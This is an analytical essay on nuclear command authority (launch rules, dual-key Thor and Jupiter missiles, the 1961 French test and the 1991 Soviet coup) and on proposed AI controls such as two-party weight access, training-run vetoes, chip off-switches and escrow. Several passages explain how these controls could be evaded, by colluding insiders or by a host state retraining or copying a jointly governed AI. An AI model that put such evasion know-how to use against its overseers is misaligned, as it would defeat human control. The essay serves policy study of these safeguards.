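| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter | The next two people in the line of succession must consent | Any use, if they cannot be reached in a reasonable time |
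| Blair | End launch on warning, retire the silo missiles, and adopt a policy or law against first use | Retaliation, with far more time to decide |

The Markey–Lieu bill defines first use as any nuclear attack that the president orders before the defense secretary and the chairman have confirmed a nuclear strike. Read literally, this includes retaliation if neither official can be reached, and Blair's account of missed calls suggests that this could happen. The definition is also too permissive in some cases, because once the two officials have confirmed a strike on an ally, it does not limit the president to attacking whoever was responsible. Wellerstein raised a similar worry about no-first-use rules in general, asking whether a single nuclear terrorist attack would leave the president free to order any nuclear strike.

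The Betts–Waxman plan addresses forged or hacked orders that appear to come from the president, a problem the bills mostly ignore. Its weakness is that it relies on the defense secretary and the attorney general, both of whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Their refusal might usefully delay a launch and alarm the rest of the government, but a determined president could look for a replacement who agreed. Gronlund and her colleagues chose the vice president and the Speaker, whom the president cannot dismiss. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they are less likely to fail for the same reason as the president, though a vice president of the same party is not fully independent.

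### Objections and replies

Defenders of sole authority argue that a president would have no time to consult a second official, let alone Congress, while missiles are in the air. This is a good objection to requiring consent for retaliation, but a much weaker one to rules for first use, where the president usually chooses the moment. Blair conceded one hard case, in which a country such as North Korea seemed about to launch an unstoppable strike. The Markey–Lieu bill would forbid the president to pre-empt it without approval from Congress, which might not vote in time.

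A two-person rule is harder to reconcile with deterrence, because an enemy could try to block a launch by killing or isolating one of the two people. Wellerstein replies that the system could fall back to one person in circumstances set beforehand. That would counter the enemy's tactic, but it would also give a president who wants to avoid a veto a reason to decide while the other official is out of reach. Limiting the fallback to a confirmed nuclear attack would remove most of that incentive.

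Allies may also rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first, and Blair told Jacobson that some Democrats shared the view that ambiguity about it deters enemies. In January 2017 the outgoing vice president, Joe Biden, said it was hard to envision a plausible scenario in which the United States would need to use them first. The disagreement is about whether conventional forces alone can deter a large non-nuclear attack on an ally, and changing the number of people who decide on a launch cannot settle it.

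Requiring Congress to authorise a launch draws two opposite objections. The first is that Congress would never agree in time, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Wellerstein suspects that the backers of these bills expect this. The second, from a 1986 analysis he cites, is that Congress has often been willing to enable presidents to wage war and that some members are more belligerent than the president. He also warns that a small group may fall into groupthink, while members of a large one may each leave the responsibility to the others.

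The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, has tested Congress's power to restrain the president. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing the president to end the fighting. It did not have the force of law, and Trump ignored it, as Murray reported in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. In November the Senate rejected another resolution by 48 to 51, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

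That record is a poor guide to how the Markey–Lieu bill would work. At present a divided Congress lets a war continue, but under the bill a divided Congress would leave a first strike unlawful. Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that this would help military leaders reject an order that arrived without proof of authorisation. That is probably true of the senior officers on the conference call, but the launch crews would still see only matching codes unless the Pentagon changed its procedures so that the war room withheld the launch message until it had that proof.

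### The bills in late 2026

None of these proposals had become law by November 2026. Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill in September 2016 and have reintroduced it repeatedly. Sen. Edward Markey's office announced one reintroduction in *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023). The 2025 Senate version had seven sponsors. Its last recorded action as of March 2026 was referral to the Foreign Relations Committee the day it was introduced, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Legislative Design* still listed the House version as in committee in June 2026. The summary from Peters' office lists two co-sponsors for his bill.

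The subject became urgent again that autumn. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reported the appeal on 30 October. Four days later the Democrats, who have provided most of the support for these bills, won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

Any bill still in committee lapses when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A president could therefore veto a bill that removed the power to launch, and the veto would stand unless many Republicans voted to override it.

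### How other nuclear states decide

Nuclear states commonly leave the launch decision to one leader, but several appear to do it differently. Wellerstein compared their arrangements in 2019, relying partly on interviews and other scholars, and stressed how much remains uncertain. The table follows his account, updated for later changes in Pakistan and North Korea.

| State | Who decides | Must anyone else agree? |
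|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | No, and the military is meant to have no discretion |
| France | President | Possibly: a senior officer on the president's staff holds half of the codes |
| Russia | President, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase | Apparently two of the three must act, but whether the president must be one of them is unknown |
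| China | The heads of two committees | In principle yes, but one person heads both |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, as chair of the National Command Authority | Unclear |
| Israel | Prime minister and defence minister | Reportedly yes |
| North Korea | The country's leader | No, under a law of 2022 |

China's arrangement appears to require two people, but Xi Jinping holds both posts, so in practice he has sole authority. Israel reportedly avoids this problem by giving the second role to another minister when the prime minister is also defence minister, as has often happened. Without such a provision, a reform that named two offices could lose its effect when an ordinary reshuffle gave both to one person.

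The French and Russian systems show that a state can split the means of ordering a strike without giving up on deterrence, though it is less clear that they restrain the leader. The French officer works for the president. The Russian president appoints the other two briefcase holders, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. If any two briefcases are enough, those two might be able to order a strike without him. That would insure against the loss of the president, but it would also create a new way to launch without his consent.

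In November 2025, a constitutional amendment in Pakistan put the army chief in charge of all the armed forces and abolished the separate post of chairman of the joint chiefs. It also created a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister still formally chairs the body that decides on nuclear use, but in practice the army chief now has more say over who runs the nuclear forces and what advice reaches the prime minister.

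North Korea went further in leaving the decision to one person. Its 2022 law gives the leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons and requires an immediate and automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify who or what would carry out that strike.

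## Who holds the keys when authority is shared or disputed?

In most of the cases so far, one government controlled the weapon and everyone agreed which government that was. But some weapons could be used only with the consent of two governments, and others were on territory where the government was losing control of its army or had just ceased to exist. In these cases, custody, codes and recognised authority often belonged to different people, and events showed which of the three mattered most.

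### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains how the two countries came to share control of them. The United States had proposed to run the sites with its own servicemen, which was politically awkward for the British government. In Bermuda in March 1957, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed that the Royal Air Force (RAF) would operate the missiles and that the warheads would stay under American control, as US law required.

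Each Thor launch needed two keys. An RAF officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each country had a real veto because its own people at the site controlled something the other needed.

The British veto covered only the Thor missiles. Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control, and Communications* notes that Britain also provided bases for American nuclear bombers and, from March 1961, for American missile submarines. American crews operated those weapons, so an RAF officer who refused to turn his key would not have prevented their use.

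Sharing also had a military drawback. From 1958 the United States supplied bombs for British aircraft, including 72 Valiant bombers, and kept the bombs in strict custody. According to Cheng, this limited the RAF's ability to disperse its aircraft before an attack. The safeguard against British misuse therefore left the bombers easier to destroy on the ground.

The cost of a British key came up again in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive in Britain. According to Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, Lord Kennet asked what it would cost to have a British "finger on the safety catch" for them. Lord Belstead replied for the government that Britain had owned and manned the Thor missiles, apart from a small American force that looked after the warheads. He then discussed what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles itself. His answer implies that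 ministers thought a key came with ownership of the missile.

Shared control may now be returning to Britain. The commentator walberque argues in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* that American bombs have arrived at the base and that some are probably meant for British F-35A aircraft. He bases the first claim on his reading of aircraft movements.

### Kennedy's order about the Jupiters

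Italy and Turkey hosted Jupiter missiles on similar terms. Turkey agreed in October 1959 to take 15 of them near Izmir. The host country had the missiles, the United States had the warheads, and the decision to launch had to go through NATO's supreme commander.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy worried that someone might fire a Jupiter missile if the Soviet Union attacked the missile sites. According to History News Network, he pressed Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, at a White House meeting until Nitze agreed to send the commanders their instructions again. Within an hour, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered the NATO commander to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's permission. The order covered Italy and Turkey, applied even to a non-nuclear attack, and allowed the American custodians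 to disable the weapons instead of destroying them.

Because the missiles had no coded locks, the order relied on a few Americans on a base full of the host country's troops. The order also shows that the host's key was a weak guarantee. Turkey could refuse to launch, but if Soviet aircraft had bombed its bases, American soldiers had orders to wreck the missiles before Turkish crews could use them to retaliate.

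The key also gave Turkey little say over whether it kept the missiles. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he would remove them. Washington then had to coordinate the withdrawal carefully with Italy and Turkey, which had signed agreements to accept the missiles, according to a Wilson Center blog post. The two governments could affect how the withdrawal happened, but Kennedy had already traded the missiles away.

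### A French bomb and a generals' revolt

By April 1961 France had exploded three nuclear devices near Reggane, in the Sahara some 1,500 kilometres southwest of Algiers, and was preparing a fourth. On 21 April four generals who opposed Algerian independence revolted and took control of Algiers. According to Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* (2022), the test site's leaders then received conflicting instructions from Paris and Algiers about whether to go ahead with the test. Nobody could be sure which side the many soldiers stationed there would take.

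The general in charge of the testing grounds, Jean Thiry, refused to obey the rebels. His staff exploded the device on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. It yielded less than one kiloton, although its designers had expected between 6 and 18. The staff had driven its plutonium core about 50 kilometres to the firing range in a 2CV, a small, cheap family car.

Historians disagree about why the test went ahead that day. The traditional explanation, that the government wanted to keep the bomb from the rebels, goes back to a two-page 1968 article by Donald Brennan, who relied mainly on one anonymous participant, "Dr. X". The French strategist Bruno Tertrais later examined the episode in much more detail. He found that the staff had little time to prepare and that the weather was poor, and concluded that the timing was "at least partly political". But he found no evidence that the rebels seriously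 planned to seize the bomb, or that the scientists deliberately reduced its yield. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), a commentary on a draft of his study, highlights President Charles de Gaulle's wish to make a public show of authority as another motive.

Some testimony supports the older story. The website CockpitDZ, not a strong source, quotes the physicist Yves Rocard, a leading figure in the French bomb programme, as saying that the team skipped basic weather precautions to rid the site of any atomic bomb. Tertrais's own introduction to a later volume, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), also describes the rebels as wanting Thiry to hand over the device. These accounts can be reconciled, because the rebels may have demanded that Thiry obey them without having any plan for the bomb, and the officials in charge could not have known that they had no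 plan.

No code protected the device, and France's early arrangements for controlling its weapons were generally rudimentary. De Gaulle thought his commanders would recognise a genuine order by his voice. But the two sides were fighting over whose authority to recognise. Thiry had custody of the device, so his decision about whom to obey determined who controlled it.

China may have had a similar episode. Around December 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Communist Party's chief in Xinjiang is believed to have indirectly threatened to seize the Lop Nor test site. Sokolski and Tertrais's volume links this turmoil to a hurried test in December 1967, which some observers considered a failure.

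### Two allies at odds

The dual-key system was designed for a host and a custodian who faced a common enemy. In 1974 Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their territory, came close to war over Cyprus. Many battlefield weapons still had no coded locks, and the US secretary of defense reportedly learned that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons.

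Nobody disputed that only the American president could release the American nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey. But for a weapon without a lock, the president's authority depended on a small American guard that might have had to hold off an ally's army. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, American weapons in Germany in the mid-1970s were so badly secured that a small group of terrorists could easily have stolen some. As far as anyone knows, nobody took a weapon in 1974, but this was due more to the restraint of the Greek and Turkish forces than to the strength of the guard.

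### Three briefcases in Moscow

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and announced that they were in charge. The Soviet Union, like Russia today, had three nuclear briefcases, known as "Chegets". The plotters took Gorbachev's, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of them. At some point during the coup they apparently had all three.

How much this would have let them do is uncertain. Sources disagree about how Russia's three briefcases work. In the account given earlier, two of the three holders must act. Some sources say that all three and a commander of the strategic forces must agree, and others that any one holder can order a strike. The general staff and the rocket forces may also have been able to send launch orders together without the political leaders' permission.

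The briefcases were useless without the nuclear command system, and the chiefs of the three Soviet strategic services decided to cut the plotters off from it. General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the strategic forces, also visibly lowered the alert level of the mobile missiles, allegedly to reassure Washington. The writer Peter Pry gives a less comforting explanation, that the missiles went back to their garrisons so that commanders could supervise the crews directly. Pry also says the plotters had put the nuclear forces on alert before they announced a new government.

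In both versions, the officers who ran the communications and the missiles decided the outcome. Gorbachev, the lawful president, could do nothing. The plotters had the devices that were supposed to prove authority, but the people who had to act on their signals did not accept them. As with the French test, the details should be treated with caution, because Henry Sokolski warns in the volume's preface that key participants in such crises may have reasons to embellish or lie.

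In the years that followed, some Russians treated the briefcase as a trophy. In July 1993 the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, abruptly took the Cheget of Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, commander of the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. When Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his chief of security, Alexander Korzhakov, illegally took Yeltsin's Cheget and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." The coup attempt of August 1991 suggests that he was wrong, or at least that he would have needed the general staff to agree with him.

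### Ukraine's warheads

Western governments also worried about Soviet weapons far from Moscow. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, described fears just after the coup that ethnic conflict could lead to the seizure of weapons in the outlying republics. Rebels in Azerbaijan had already stormed the perimeter of an army base in January 1990 and tried to steal the nuclear weapons there. In response, the Soviet army hurriedly moved its short-range weapons out of the smaller republics. According to the research centre VCDNP, its senior fellow Nikolai Sokov has described several occasions between 1990 and 1992 when the authorities nearly lost control of weapons or weapons-grade material because of political turmoil.

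Ukraine was a harder case because long-range missiles and bombers remained there after the Soviet Union broke up, while the launch codes and command network were in Moscow. Ukraine had no lawful role in the old chain of command, but it was now a sovereign state with foreign nuclear weapons on its territory.

Ukraine's new government tried to use its physical position to prevent Russia from launching the weapons still in Ukraine in late 1991, and later ordered a study of whether it could bypass the launch codes. The loyalty of the officers was also in doubt. After a communication error, Ukrainian officers received an order to swear an oath to Russia. Leaders in Kyiv responded by blocking the withdrawal of short-range weapons and taking steps to gain access to the launch control systems of the long-range ones. The volume dates this episode to spring 1991, before Ukraine was independent, so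 the correct year is probably 1992.

The codes kept Ukraine from using the weapons, but custody gave it bargaining power, because Russia and the United States both wanted the warheads removed and Ukraine could delay that. It gave them up in return for compensation and written security assurances, and the last ones left for Russia in 1996. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine might eventually have bypassed the codes, since a state with engineers, time and undisturbed possession has a much better chance of defeating a lock than a thief does.

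| Case | Custody | Codes or keys | Recognised authority | What proved decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | British crews had the missiles, Americans the warheads | One key each | Both governments | Custody, which gave each a veto |
| Jupiters in Turkey, 1962 | Turkey had the missiles, Americans the warheads | No coded locks | Shared on paper, but Kennedy insisted on the last word | American custody of the warheads |
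| French test, 1961 | General Thiry's test site | None | Paris, challenged by Algiers | Custody by an officer loyal to Paris |
| Greece and Turkey, 1974 | Small American units on allied bases | Many weapons had no coded lock | The US president | American custody, which nobody is known to have challenged by force |
| Soviet coup, 1991 | The Soviet armed forces | The plotters had the briefcases | Gorbachev, challenged by the plotters | Commanders who controlled the network |
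| Ukraine after 1991 | Forces on Ukrainian soil, with divided loyalties | Moscow | Disputed | Codes prevented use, and custody gave bargaining power |

### Helping a rival to lock its weapons

Each superpower had an interest in the other keeping control of its weapons, since a stolen or mistakenly launched missile could start a war that neither wanted. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States acted on that interest. He compared American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to the less successful attempts to cooperate with China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers compare AI with nuclear weapons, summarises the study.

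He found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both mattered. A state can share a simple idea, such as requiring a code before a weapon will arm, without revealing much. A more complex device requires engineers on both sides to work closely together, and each side risks exposing sensitive information about its own weapons, so they need a good deal of trust before they start.

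Cooperation on coded locks fits this pattern. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and that a history of contact between the two countries' experts was an important reason it worked. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. That fear was reasonable, since American commanders had accepted locks partly because locks let them disperse their own weapons.

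Ding's finding suggests that the risk of giving rivals "Permissive Action Links for AI" depends on the lock's design. A state might describe a simple lock to a rival at little risk. If the lock relies on how the chips or the model work, teaching a rival to build it could reveal what the rival most wants to know. RAND adds that many safety techniques also improve an AI's abilities. For example, developers use human ratings of an AI's answers to make it safer, but the same method can train it to follow any set of values. A test of skill at cyber attacks could also help someone train that skill.

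RAND therefore favours starting with less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. It answers the objection that Chinese researchers would soon discover most American techniques anyway by arguing that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress became much faster. Neither side can test that claim yet. The state of nuclear cooperation is not encouraging either. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reported that competition between the United States and China had derailed official engagement on the subject. It co-hosted an unofficial meeting of experts from the two countries in July 2026 to continue the discussion.

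As far as the public record shows, no nuclear state has ever given a rival a key to its own weapons. The United States helped the Soviet Union lock Soviet weapons with Soviet codes, but had no say in when they were unlocked. The dual-key missiles, which needed two governments' consent to launch, were shared between allies.

### A joint key to a global AI

States that agreed to create a superintelligent steward for the whole world would probably not let any one of them hold override authority alone. They might give each government a credential and require several governments to approve any correction. How much power each credential gave a government would depend on who had physical control of the steward's computers and weights.

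Suppose five states each held a credential, any three could approve a correction to the model, and all the computers were in one of the five. If that state ignored the agreement, its engineers might be able to retrain the model on machines they already ran. The other four credentials would then be only symbolic, like a nuclear briefcase after the network's operators had disconnected it.

A foreign key could work as a veto, as Britain's did, only if people loyal to the foreign state controlled something the engineers needed, such as part of the computing equipment, or a component that approves changes and that the host could not quickly replace. Foreign staff on the site would also need a way to stop an unauthorised change, and they would face the same difficulty as the American custodians in Turkey if the host's soldiers forced their way in.

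A host state could use the steward as leverage even if it respected the locks. It could delay corrections that everyone else wanted, or threaten to cut off the steward's power unless the others met its demands. Ukraine's warheads were useful to bargain with even though nobody needed them from day to day, and a steward that ran food supplies or financial systems would give its host far more leverage. The host might also copy the weights and look for a way around the locks in private, whereas Ukraine could not keep copies of the warheads it returned to Russia.

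Giving every state a complete copy of the steward would remove the single host but create several stewards. Each state could correct its own copy but would have no veto over the others, much as Britain had no key to the American bombers on its airfields.

The agreement would also need to survive coups and civil wars. Of the nine states that Sokolski and Tertrais's volume lists as having built nuclear weapons, four (China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia) had a severe political crisis that affected the security or control of those weapons. If each of five key-holding states had the same four-in-nine chance of such a crisis, and the crises were independent, the probability that at least one state would have one is

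1 − (5/9)⁵ ≈ 0.95.

This is a crude figure from a small sample, and the states in it had nuclear weapons for different lengths of time. Even so, an agreement meant to last for decades should specify what happens when two people claim to speak for the same key holder. One option is to suspend that government's key until the dispute ends and let the other key holders act without it. That would discourage plotters from staging a coup to get the key, but the other key holders would need to agree on when a government's leadership was in dispute, and some might benefit from claiming that it was.

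Under rules of this kind, the people at the data centre still would not know whom to obey in the meantime. An engineer could have to choose between competing orders, as Thiry and the Soviet commanders did. France also had a way to end its dispute that might not work for a steward. Once Thiry's staff had exploded the device, the rebels had nothing left to take at Reggane. Deleting a steward would have the same effect only if nobody had kept a copy.

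## Which nuclear controls have been applied to AI?

The two-person rule is the only nuclear control described so far that AI companies have adopted in a recognisable form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires two people to approve access to a model's weights. Coded locks and shared keys for AI exist only as designs and proposals. Companies halted some of their most advanced work in the summer of 2026, but no outsider held a key that could have forced them to.

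### Two people to reach the weights

Anthropic announced a two-party authorisation rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It adopted stricter precautions because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation among the measures that protect the model's weights. In a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls and described this one as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

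The rule protects the weights from theft, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. It forces a dishonest employee, or a hacker who has taken over one employee's account, to deceive or recruit a second person to get access. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. For example, if the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes an hour, copying them would take 100 hours, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.

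*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant threats to model weights. Its examples include people who got remote IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated images, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Two-party approval directly addresses an insider acting alone. It would do less against a hiring scheme that placed several people in the same company, because they could approve one another's requests.

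Anthropic's policy requires its security controls to withstand thieves including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, according to a LessWrong post that quotes it, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. The policy excludes insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. The nuclear two-person rule mainly restrains people who already have authorised access, such as launch officers and weapons technicians. Anthropic adopted a two-person procedure without claiming the full protection that the nuclear version aims for, though it said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated and state-backed insiders.

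*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a different first line of defence, in which staff get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and a dedicated team monitors how they use it. Limiting access reduces the number of staff who could attempt theft, while two-party approval restrains those who still have access.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the most sensitive models, would extend two-party approval to operations on the weights and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. One of the two people would have to be a designated custodian, and each could hold only part of a key. The standard builds on a control from NIST, the US standards agency, which advises organisations to rotate the pairs to make collusion harder. NIST also tells them to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when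 someone must act at once to protect the public. Applying the rule to shutdown commands as well as to copying weights could delay an engineer trying to stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic's two-party approval rule binds its employees but not the company itself. Anthropic chose the rule, appoints the approvers, and said it might turn off the new measures if it found that a model did not need them. The nuclear two-person rule also does not bind the highest authority.

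### Votes on a training run

A more ambitious proposal would give outsiders a veto before a dangerous model exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a highly capable model takes thousands of specialised chips, which manufacturers could modify to start a job only if every required party had signed it cryptographically. The signatories might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and any of them could veto a risky training run by refusing to sign.

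Sastry and colleagues cited permissive action links as a precedent and described them as locks that need several authorised people to open. A coded lock alone does not require more than one person, so their proposal is closer to the dual-key control of Thor missiles in Britain.

They called the idea speculative and said that only extreme scenarios might justify it. A veto would stop one reckless developer from acting alone, but it would also let each veto holder block useful work. The voters would need to understand the planned run, and some of its details might be trade secrets. A cryptographic proof might solve this by confirming a claim about the run without revealing anything else, but that would need more research.

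Error rates depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five parties vote independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe run and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. If all five must sign, they block 41% of safe runs (1 − 0.9⁵) and approve 1 in 100,000 dangerous ones. If any three signatures are enough, they block fewer than 1% of safe runs but approve about 1 in 117 dangerous ones. As with launch officers, a shared cause of error would make these figures worse.

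The proposal would also become less effective over time, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. A training run that needs thousands of controlled chips today may later fit on chips that nobody controls. Using a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a vote on training does little to stop someone who has stolen the weights.

### An off-switch inside the chip

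Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out in detail how a chip could refuse to run without permission. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, and would work as follows:

1. The block generates a new random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
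2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

An owner could not reuse an old licence, because each licence works with only one random number. A thief who took the chip apart would find no secret in the main design, because the signing key stays with the authoriser. The thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip's ordinary circuits, and Petrie puts the blocks beside those circuits to make this harder. Ten thousand blocks would add about 0.5% to the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

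The chip would run only while it held a valid licence, so nobody would need to send it a command to stop. Petrie chose this because no signal can reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. However, a failure in the licensing system could shut down chips in legitimate use, and if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good. He therefore recommends backups in several places, licences that last for days in case communications fail, and keys that work only when several independent parties cooperate. The American commanders who resisted coded locks in 1962 also worried about losing contact with a distant headquarters.

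Petrie published a design but no working chip. He acknowledged that chips take years to design and manufacture, that the leading chip designers would have to do much of the work, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use. He left open who should grant the licences, mentioning national regulators and groups of countries as options.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, also describes a milder scheme from RAND, in which a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Parts of the idea have a commercial precedent in an Intel product that unlocks chip features for customers who pay. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects a complete shutdown as too drastic in many cases because it would also stop other work on the same machines. It proposes adjustable limits that the AI model could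 not access. For a steward running several essential services, a gradual limit would work better than a switch that stopped them all.

Any lock on new chips would leave the old ones unlocked. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large share of the world's computing power will stay outside such controls for a substantial period. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, the unlocked chips would provide an eighth of the total computing power after 30 months, though they could still do everything they could do before.

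### Programmable rules for chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that could check how an AI chip is being used, whereas an off-switch can only allow or block its use. A tamper-proof case would hold the chip and a second processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or the method. If someone tried to open the case, the system would wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Later permissive action links also disable the weapon if someone tampers with them, but a factory can restore it.

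The second processor could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Such a group could require several states to approve a large training run. To keep the rules current, the processor could block any chip that had not installed an update in, say, the past three months.

One possible rule on copying weights would let them leave a chip only in encrypted form, which only approved chips could decrypt. A thief could still copy the file but could not use it without breaking the encryption or getting an approved chip.

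Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the system is technically feasible, but thought that it could take several years to develop and that early versions might be less secure. It would probably govern only the models that need the most computing. The processor could not detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone searching for software flaws planned to fix them or use them in an attack. A state that made its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones.

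They also accepted that worldwide control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main answer was to require several major states to approve every rule. They also described a version that could only verify claims, not block anything, and so would give governments no new power to coerce.

An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), hoped for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the components between 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. In February 2026, Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* still said the technology might need several more years.

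### Chips in escrow

Patell and Guest were looking for ways to keep rivals from attacking the United States if it seemed about to build AI that would let it dominate every other country. The United States could promise not to use the AI to threaten their survival, but a country that expected to become so powerful would have little reason to keep its word.

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand assets to an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. AI chips may suit this purpose because the United States could still use them remotely while someone else held them. It could keep a large number of chips in a country it did not control, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

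The escrow can deter a government that would otherwise attack only if the expected loss outweighs the gain. Suppose a government values domination at $1 trillion and expects an 80% chance that the host would manage to destroy the chips. The escrow would then have to hold chips worth at least $1.25 trillion to that government, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Patell and Guest doubt that any politically acceptable amount would be enough. Very capable AI might also make the country so rich that the deposit no longer mattered.

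Patell and Guest raised two further problems with escrow. If the agreement returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack, which is one reason to prefer chips that could stay abroad indefinitely. The United States might also use its new power to take the assets back. The host could reduce that risk by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so that the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same moment. Patell and Guest called escrow speculative, thought it very unlikely that the United States would now agree to it, and were not sure that it should.

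Escrow would be a way to punish a government for misusing an AI, but it would not correct the AI. The host could still cut off whatever was running on its chips, which would give it a limited power to stop an AI, like the power the American custodians had over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

The same paper makes a related proposal for weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest cite permissive action links as evidence that states can credibly lock weapons, but they point out that a link prevents use by an individual, not by the armed forces as a whole. A lock on a government would have to work even if the government wanted to remove it.

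### Is the comparison any use?

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on other parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by the peace and conflict researcher Sophia Hatz, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She groups them by subject: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. She mentions locks on weapons only in passing, through Ding's study of whether rivals could share them.

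Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has a narrow purpose, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies do much of the research, and the technology changes quickly. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt that the bomb was dangerous.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Concepts such as deterrence help people describe how AI rivalry resembles nuclear rivalry and how it differs. The comparison also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Bold proposals for AI also become easier to discuss, because governments once took equally bold nuclear ones seriously.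 Hatz adds that people can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Hatz's argument is strongest on warnings. Her comparison between warheads and model weights shows why a lock for AI has to control copies, which a lock on a bomb never had to do. Her third use is weaker, since a similar proposal from the 1940s does not make a new one more workable. Hatz also included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so most of their authors already thought the comparison worthwhile. The review therefore shows how researchers use the comparison, but cannot show that it leads to better policy.

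### Who can stop a frontier system now?

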